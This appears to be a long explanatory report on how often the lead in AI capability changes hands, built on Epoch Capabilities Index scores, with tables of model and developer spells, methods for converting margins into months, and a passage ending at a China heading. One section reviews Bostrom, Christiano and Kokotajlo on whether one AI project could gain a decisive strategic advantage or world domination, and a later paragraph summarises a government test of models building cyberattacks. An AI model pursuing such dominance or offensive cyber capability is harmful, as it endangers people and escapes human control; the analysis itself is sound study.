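# How often the lead in AI capability changes hands, compared with other technologies

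## What counts as a lead, and why its length matters

The lead in artificial intelligence (AI) belongs to whoever scores highest on a stated measure at a stated date. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) one score for general capability. Epoch AI starts its comparison with the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and counts 17 leading models after it through June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. The leading developer has changed much less often, and the leading country has been the United States throughout.

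### One history, three counts

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, release four models in a year, and everyone agrees on one test to score them.

| Date | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Alder 1 | 100 |
| 1 March | Alder 2 | 104 |
| 1 June | Birch 1 | 107 |
| 1 August | Birch 2 | 112 |

The model in the lead changes three times, in March, June and August. The developer in the lead changes once, in June, when Birch passes Alder. If both firms are American, the country in the lead never changes. The same table could support claims that the lead changes hands constantly or hardly ever. A count of lead changes is therefore meaningful only if it specifies whether the holder is a model, a developer or a country.

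A *spell* is the unbroken time one holder keeps the lead. Alder 2's spell lasted three months, while Alder's spell as a developer lasted five. Birch 2 still leads at the end of the year, so we know only that its spell lasts at least five months.

The *margin* is how far the leader is ahead, in the units of the measure. In August, Birch 2 was 5 points ahead of Birch 1 and 8 points ahead of Alder's best model, so the margin between developers was 8 points.

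The *lag* is the time a follower takes to reach a level the leader had earlier. Alder scored 104 in March and Birch first scored that much in June, a lag of three months. The lag also depends on the level chosen, and at 100 it was five months. A long spell in the lead can go with a short lag, since a country could lead for ten years with a rival never more than six months behind.

### How Epoch builds the index

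AI developers do not agree on one test, and they report results on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. Epoch AI finds that a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and their scores no longer show which is better. No single benchmark therefore covers the whole period since GPT-4.

Epoch's solution is to put more than 50 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* compares the method to Item Response Theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, in which the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions come out of the same calculation. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A logistic curve then links them:

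expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With an invented slope of 0.2, a model 5 points above that level should score about 73%, one 20 points above it 98%, and one 25 points above it 99%. The last two models differ by 5 points of capability but only about one percentage point of test score, because the benchmark is saturated at that level.

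A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores Epoch has collected. This is possible because the models' test results overlap. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, test 2 connects them. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The numbers have no meaning beyond that, although Epoch noted when it launched the index that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

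Combining results into one number is easier to defend because models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at other things too. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A specialist model could still excel in its own field and get a mediocre ECI.

The uncertainty is a bigger problem for counting leads. In the data Epoch AI used for its count, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro leads with 161.29 (confidence interval 158.43 to 170.30), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 161.00 (158.16 to 169.22). The lead is 0.29 points, while each interval is more than 11 points wide. The overlap alone does not prove a tie, because some of that width probably reflects doubt about where the top of the scale lies, which would move both scores together. Epoch treats any increase in the central estimate as a lead change,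 however small, and acknowledges that several spells would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant increases.

Old scores can also change, because Epoch fits all the data jointly and a new benchmark can shift the score of a model nobody has retested. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, scores 138.81 in one Epoch table and 140.85 in another. Changes in how Epoch pools results from different settings of the same model may explain part of the difference, but two points is still several times the margin between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5. Epoch says such shifts rarely change the ranking much. Still, for a spell in 2023, today's index might show a different leader from the one people saw at the time.

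The index can miss a lead when outsiders have barely tested the leading model. Epoch's data include an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview but give it no ECI score. Developers can also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail. Several of the leading Chinese developers release open weights, so this affects the comparison between countries.

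Google DeepMind, whose models are in the ranking, funded the paper behind the method, though Epoch AI describes the index as an independent product. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls the work "just an early attempt". The index is good enough to show roughly who is in front, but it is unreliable for leads of half a point.

### Why anyone wants the number

One reason comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether a single AI project could dictate the future. He defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) chapter summary for an online reading group. A project with this advantage might use it to set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body for the whole world.

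Whether a project gets that far depends on its lead over the runner-up compared with the speed of the "takeoff", the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the runner-up is four months behind and takeoff lasts three years, the runner-up has only four months left when the leader finishes. If takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes three months before the runner-up starts. Bostrom thought that even overlapping takeoffs could leave a decisive gap, because a project slightly behind in time may be far behind in ability when progress is accelerating. The lags he found in past technology races ran from a few months to a few years, so his argument depends on a fast takeoff. He also allowed that other factors could change the gap, such as how quickly ideas spread and whether governments seize the gains.

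Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a dissent that Grace published alongside the summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does less research than everyone else put together. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. This part of his argument weakens as budgets grow, because by the same arithmetic a project spending $100 billion would need a 100-fold jump. Grace also noted that an AI could be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts combined and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if its maker has sold copies to thousands of customers with different aims.

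Christiano expected something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, a scenario known as soft takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that picture but argued that one project might still take over. He reasoned that if the Germany of 1939 were sent back to 1910, it could probably beat the entire world, so a technological lead of about thirty years was enough, at least once the industrial era was under way. If history ran ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead would be between four months and three years, which technology projects have fairly often. A company could then hold on to its lead by keeping discoveries secret for a few years while investors funded it, since leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo put the chance of one project gaining a decisive strategic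 advantage, given a soft takeoff, at 30% or more.

The main objection in the replies, pressed by Christiano, was that a company that keeps its discoveries secret gives up the revenue from selling them. In a fast-growing economy, it soon has less to spend on research than rivals who sell and reinvest. His objection was about companies, and he agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

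Kokotajlo later found what he considered a worse mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that his original argument "was wrong" because he had confused a lead counted in secret ideas (a margin) with a lead counted in time (a lag). Suppose the field produces 10 ideas a year and the leader has 30 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If research speeds up tenfold, to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead. The thirty-year lead that would have let it conquer the world at the old pace amounted to 300 ideas. The leader still needs ten times as many secret ideas as it has, so the speed-up has not helped.

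If every project kept everything secret, the lag would at least hold steady. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the lag stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research that everyone can use, the lag shrinks dramatically. He still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. The argument now depends mainly on that share, and he gave no measurement of it for any company.

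### A pause that depends on a lead

The length of a lead also affects a safety commitment made by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary safety framework, and the version that took effect on 24 February includes a scenario headed "Anthropic in the lead". The scenario applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that case, Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this. The promise ends once the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

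Anthropic puts no number on "significant" or "soon". It defines "highly capable" more specifically, as able to fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. The working test in February was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, and Anthropic has since revised the underlying threshold. Topping the ECI for seven weeks would not meet this condition. The lead Anthropic describes is a forecast lag, the time competitors will take to reach a level that Anthropic has only just reached or is about to reach.

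The previous policy had no such condition. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

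Anthropic may also pause when it is not ahead. It promises to delay where necessary if all competitors with such models can show that their risks are contained and Anthropic cannot yet match them. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The July version of the policy keeps the lead condition in the same words, but only the binding promise to wait when competitors have not shown that their own models are safe depends on the lead.

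The length of the lead limits how long that promise lasts. If the nearest competitor is four months behind and the safety work takes six, the promise ends with two months of work left, or sooner if Anthropic has misjudged the competitor's model, which it has never seen. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the scenario applies.

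## Counting lead changes among AI models and developers

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Both figures come from the study in which Epoch AI found a median spell in the lead of about seven weeks. Epoch counts a model as taking the lead if it outscores every earlier model, and as keeping it until the next release that does the same. The count starts with GPT-4 because Epoch has little data on older models. Some of those could also have had long spells in the lead, though Epoch thinks this is unlikely based on provisional scores.

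### The count by model

Epoch lists only the six longest spells. Its scores and release dates give the rest.

| Took the lead | Model | Developer | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 352 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 40 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 38 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 84 |
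| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 96 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 98 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 22 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 55 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 58 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 42 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 28 |
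| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 49 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 47 by 9 June, unfinished |

Epoch counts 17 leaders after GPT-4, while the table has 16. Same-day releases are a likely reason. On 5 February 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 (155.55 points) and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex (155.85). Both beat the previous leader, so counting Opus 4.6 as a leader for zero days brings the total to 17. Including GPT-4 would also give 17, but Epoch's wording excludes it. The discrepancy hardly affects the median, which is 49 days, or seven weeks, for the 15 finished spells after GPT-4.

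Spells have become shorter. The six that began in 2024 lasted 65 days on average, and the nine finished ones that began in 2025 or 2026 lasted 44. Shorter spells would be expected if developers release more often while the frontier rises at a steady pace. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. At that rate, the top score rises by less than 2 points in 44 days.

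The dates are uncertain. The later analysis dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, six days after the date implied by the lead study. With that date, o1 would have led for 104 days, and Epoch's observation that no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days or more would be false.

A bigger question is whether a lead should start when a developer announces a model or when customers can use it. Epoch's table lists o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. If the announcement counted, o3 would have led for 172 days, until o3-pro replaced it in June 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have led. The version OpenAI announced in December may have differed from the one it released in April, so the release date is the safer choice for a count based on test scores. However, some of these leads began inside the company months before the table shows them.

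### The count by developer

The lead passed from one developer to another eight times. After GPT-4's year at the top, Anthropic led for 40 days, OpenAI for 72, Anthropic for 84, OpenAI for 194, Google DeepMind for 22, OpenAI for 216, Google DeepMind for 23, and OpenAI for 180 up to 9 June 2026. On that day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which fell just short of GPT-5.5 Pro.

OpenAI therefore led on 662 of the 831 days after Claude 3 Opus came out, or 80%. Including GPT-4's time in the lead, OpenAI's share is 86%.

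In the other eight of the 16 model changes, a newer OpenAI model overtook an older one. No rival extended its own lead this way. Whenever Anthropic or Google DeepMind took the lead, OpenAI took it back before the rival could improve on its own score, after 42 days on average. The median developer spell of 72 days is a poor guide to any particular case because OpenAI's finished spells since 2024 lasted between 72 and 216 days, while its rivals' lasted between 22 and 84. These ranges rest on only seven finished spells, but the difference is large enough that a forecaster should consider who is leading before considering how long leads usually last.

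This count uses whole days, so when two models were released on the same day, the lead goes to the one with the higher score. That matters only for 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex scored 0.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had taken the lead that day, it would have kept it for 28 days, until the release of GPT-5.4 Pro. The number of lead changes between developers would rise from eight to ten, and OpenAI's share of days in the lead would fall to 76%.

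OpenAI's record is also partly due to its Pro models, which spend more computation on each answer. Without them, Claude Opus 4.7 (156.31) would have passed GPT-5.4 (156.22) on 16 April 2026 and lost the lead a week later to GPT-5.5 (158.63). Claude Fable 5 would then have taken it on 9 June with 161.00. The lead would have changed developers 11 times. xAI's Grok 4 would also have tied with o3 to two decimal places for a month in the summer of 2025. A count based on the best available performance should include the Pro models, but they are weaker evidence of which company had the better underlying model.

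Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, may have interrupted OpenAI's 180-day spell in the lead, but it has no general ECI score and so is left out of the count. On Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 165 against 162 for GPT-5.5. That is weak evidence that it was also ahead in general capability, since a model can be unusually good at one kind of work, but it makes the 180-day figure less certain.

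Counted by country, the lead has not changed hands. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Epoch assigns Google DeepMind to the United States too. If DeepMind were classed as British because its headquarters are in London, Britain would have held the lead twice, for a total of 45 days. No Chinese model has led. The best one in Epoch's June data, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.19, about 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

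However, according to a second-hand account in Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times. That finding must concern rankings other than the ECI. Chinese models do lead on some individual tests, as the October 2026 results below show.

### Requiring a real margin

A stricter rule than Epoch's would require a challenger to beat the current leader by at least 2 or 3 points. If the challenger falls short, the leader stays the same, and the next challenger has to beat the same score by that margin.

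The test below starts in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 points. The scores for o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Epoch's later analysis, and the others come from the lead study. The two sets differ by less than 0.1 points on o1 and o3, so mixing them should introduce little error.

| Challenger | Score | Any margin | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.64 | leads | leads | leads |
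| o1 | 142.74 | leads | leads | leads |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | leads | – | – |
| o3 | 147.10 | leads | leads | leads |
| o3-pro, then GPT-5 | 150.00 (GPT-5) | both lead | one leads | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.48 | leads | – | leads |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.43 | leads | leads | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.72 | leads | – | leads |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.85 | leads | leads | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.91 | leads | leads | leads |
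| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | leads | leads | leads |

(o3-pro must score between 147.10 and 150.00, because it passed o3 and GPT-5 passed it. Wherever it falls in that range, exactly one of o3-pro and GPT-5 clears the 2-point margin.)

Of the 12 model changes in this period, eight still count if the new leader must be ahead by 2 points, and seven if it must be ahead by 3. The median completed spell in the lead grows from about eight weeks to about twelve. A fixed margin is a cruder test than statistical significance, but the result fits Epoch's expectation of moderately longer spells.

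The developer count shrinks much more. Without a margin, five of the eight developer changes fall after June 2024. With a 2-point margin, only three changes fall after that date: OpenAI takes the lead from Anthropic in September 2024, Google DeepMind takes it in November 2025, and OpenAI regains it in February 2026. Google DeepMind's brief lead in spring 2025 disappears. Its second lead lengthens from 23 days to 79 because GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 1.29 points.

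With a 3-point threshold, only the September 2024 change remains, and OpenAI then leads without a break for 635 days, up to 9 June 2026. The same scores can therefore show the top developer changing five times in two years or only once, depending on the threshold.

Neither threshold is very reliable, because two of the results depend on tiny differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.89 points higher than o1, 0.11 short of the 2-point margin. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.95 points higher than GPT-5 Pro, 0.05 short of the 3-point margin. If it had cleared that margin, Google would have held the lead for 107 days, until GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March 2026.

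The lead changes in early 2024 would probably not meet a 2-point threshold either. Epoch's trend for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. At that pace, the frontier would have gained about 1.8 points in the 112 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lead changed developers twice after Claude 3 Opus took it. At most one of those changes could have been worth 2 points, unless progress in those months was well above the trend.

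A refit of the index could also reverse GPT-5.5 Pro's 0.29-point lead over Claude Fable 5, even without a new model release. If new benchmark results raised Fable 5 by 0.3 points relative to GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic would have led from 9 June. The count by developer would then be nine instead of eight, and OpenAI's unfinished spell in the lead would have ended at 180 days.

ECI scores do shift by more than the 0.3 points that would have been enough to change the lead in June. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, according to Mantell and Stewart, their scores were 169 and 166. Much of that movement was common to both models and did not affect their order, but because the scores are given as whole numbers, the gap between them may have changed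 by a point or more.

### September to November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By Lee's scores, Fable 5.1 led the ECI for two days, the shortest lead in the record.

OpenAI had the lead in early June, Anthropic had it on 1 September, and OpenAI had it again on 3 September. The lead has therefore changed developers at least ten times. The count could be higher, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released between early June and September, has 162 points on Lee's figures. If a refit gave the June lead to Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol may have taken it back over the summer.

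After that, the ECI record is less clear. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and a month later it was tied with GPT-6 Astra at 169, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Because the scores are given in whole numbers, the tie doesn't show whether the lead changed hands. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, released publicly on 13 October, scored 166 and never led.

November was busier still. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November and Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November. Epoch tested six models on its own office work that month, and Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two of them top the ECI. The title suggests that these are Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but it doesn't show which is ahead, so it is uncertain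 which developer led at the end of the period.

Other rankings had different leaders over the same three months. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models, combines far fewer benchmarks than the ECI. The GDPx benchmark is newer and harder. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched it on 1 November with 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading.

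| Date | ECI | Artificial Analysis | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied | – |
| Late October to 1 November | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, tied | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late November | apparently Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, order unknown | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |

In September, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI, but on the Artificial Analysis index it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points, according to a blog comparison by Improvado, a marketing-software company. Improvado also reports that Fable 5.1 ranked first for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on Arena, a site that ranks models by which ones people prefer. The error bars overlapped, so Arena's ranking did not establish which model was ahead either.

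In November, Google briefly led the Artificial Analysis index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, with 65 points, moved past Gemini 4 Carbon. But TecAdmin dates Carbon's release one day after Fable 5.2's. If that date is right, Google's brief lead would appear in a count by the date Artificial Analysis published each score, but not in a count by release date. Anyone comparing lead counts from different sources will often run into this problem, since most leaderboards show only the latest scores, without release dates.

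When GDPx launched, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4% as of 26 November. Gemini 4 Carbon, which had just topped another index, came fifth with 10.9%. Going by release dates, Fable 5.2 led for eight days, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

A gap of 2.9 points on 206 tasks is about six tasks. If each task were pass or fail, each score would have a standard error of nearly 3 points, so this lead could be due to chance. The scores also depend on safety filters, which sometimes stop models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Kan and colleagues published a second ranking that excludes those fields and gives partial credit for difficult legal and financial tasks. They say OpenAI leads both rankings.

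The filters also complicate what a lead means. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards so that anyone can use it. Only approved organisations can use Mythos. A task that Fable refuses counts against Anthropic on GDPx even if Mythos could do it. This is reasonable for someone choosing a product, but it distorts estimates of which company has the most capable system.

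### Why the rankings disagree

The leading models are good at different things. In Epoch's data, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Astra ranked first in September on the general score, which combines results from the whole set of benchmarks.

The results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October, with version 5 of its index, show the same thing in more detail. Claude Opus 5.5 led overall with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57, GPT-6.1 Sol with 55 and Gemini 4 Argon with 50. The index contains nine evaluations, and six different models led at least one of them:

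| Model | Developer | Evaluations led |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 1 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 1 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, with 67%. It scored 46 on the index as a whole, 12 points behind Opus 5.5. So a claim that China has taken the lead can be true of one benchmark but badly misleading about general capability.

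The top two models are one point apart, so the choice of weights matters a good deal. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 4 percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, and lost to it by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Each test counts for 15% of the index. Moving about 13 percentage points of weight from the coding test to the science test would tie the two models overall, and few people could say with confidence that the original weights are better than these.

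The amount of computation a model may use matters even more. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on its maximum effort setting and 35 on its lowest. Artificial Analysis puts the cost per task at $10.04 for the maximum setting and $0.98 for the lowest. The 23-point gap between the settings is much larger than the model's one-point lead over its nearest rival.

Developers use this freedom when they announce a model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI ran Astra on its "xhigh" setting and compared it with Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, which if anything favoured Fable. But Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a substitute model stepped in. The two scores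 are therefore not quite comparable, and a win on one test is little evidence of a general lead anyway. TecAdmin reports that in Anthropic's own results, Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

The Artificial Analysis lead in late November also depended on a setting. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led only at maximum effort. One setting lower, the top models all tied at 62, so Anthropic led that week only for customers willing to pay for the highest setting.

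## Measuring the leader's advantage in months

The top score can rise ten points through ten lead changes of one point each or through one lead change of ten points. At the pace of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since late 2024, a developer that has just lost the lead is less than four weeks behind in the first race and almost nine months behind in the second. The race with more lead changes is the closer one, so a forecaster needs to know the size of each lead as well as the number of lead changes.

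### Turning points into time

A quick way to convert a margin into time is to divide it by the frontier's yearly gain. Epoch AI found a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals 26 days. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which dated the acceleration to April 2024, implies about 15 points a year, or 24 days per point. An 8-point margin now equals 7 months, but it equaled 16 months at the 6 points a year gained by models without reasoning.

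The other method is to count the days since the leader first passed the follower's current score. The two methods can give very different answers, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind's scores in April 2026 show. On 22 April, OpenAI's best model was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.55 points, and Google's was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 154.61. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.71.

| Date | OpenAI's margin | Google's lag by division | Google's lag by look-up |
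|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2026 | 3.94 points | 103 days | 132 days |
| 23 April 2026 | 7.10 points | 185 days | 133 days |

OpenAI first passed Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on 11 December 2025, with GPT-5.2 Pro. That date is fixed, so the look-up lag grows by one day every day until the follower improves. The lag by division jumps when the leader releases a better model, then stays constant. It also assumes that the leader gained its margin at the average pace, but OpenAI had been improving at about 18 points a year since December.

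In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present score). The look-up gives the backward-looking gap, while division gives a rough estimate of the forward-looking one if the follower improves as fast as the frontier has.

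Even looking up when the leader reached a follower's score requires a rule for which model to count from, because the score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, scored between GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March. The blogger scaling01 put its lag at 4.4 months counting from the later model and 5.3 months from the earlier one. Fitting trend lines to American and Chinese models gave 6.1 months. scaling01 used a preliminary score for Kimi K3, but the 157.33 that Epoch AI later published falls between the same two models.

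The uncertainty in the score affects the lag more than the rule does. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70, which correspond to lags of 7.1 and 2.8 months. That range is probably too wide, since some of the error would move the American scores too, but a lag quoted to a tenth of a month is still much less precise than it looks.

### How far behind each developer is

On 31 August 2026, the day before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 162.48. GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead in the June data, but a refit had since moved Claude Fable 5 past it. The table shows the results of both methods for each developer's best model in the data Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September.

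| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind, by division | Months behind, by look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.12 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.42 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.15 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.18 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
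| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.16 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.02 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.51 | 17.1 | 20.4 |

The look-up figures are all higher, mainly because Fable 5 was already 83 days old and nobody had beaten it. OpenAI's 2.7 months consists entirely of those 83 days. Its deficit was under one point, which is too small to show that it was behind. Moonshot, Google DeepMind and Alibaba have the same look-up figure because GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to pass all three of their scores.

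A single release can eliminate most of a developer's lag. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came within 3 points of the joint leaders in October. Dividing that gap by the rate of progress gives a lag of 2.6 months. Looking up when GPT-6 Astra passed Argon's level gives a lag of 40 days, from 3 September to Argon's public release on 13 October. Six weeks before that release, Google had been almost six months behind, so a large developer's current lag is weak evidence about its lag next quarter.

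### Open-weight models

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points, which is nearly seven months when divided by the monthly rate of progress.

Most of that disagreement comes from a generous matching rule. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent leader it had plausibly caught. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. An open-weight model had to beat an older leader in only 5% of the refits to count as having caught it. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the leader's, the lag rose from four months to six. The six-month figure is better for comparison with the lags in the table above, which also use central scores.

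Epoch earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap seems to have widened slightly. The gap is larger in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart place it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), or six to seven months behind. The leaders had reached 171 by then. Dividing this 11-point margin by the general rate of 14 points a year would not give a reliable lag in months, because some of these scores rest on only a few tests and the rate may not hold for cybersecurity.

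Some differences in cyber ability are hard to express in months. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, tested whether models could build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest models ran code of their own choosing, the most severe outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. Kimi K3 never did, so it lacks an ability the leaders have on this task. It was able to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, but only in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable models succeeded in six and seven.

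### China and the United States

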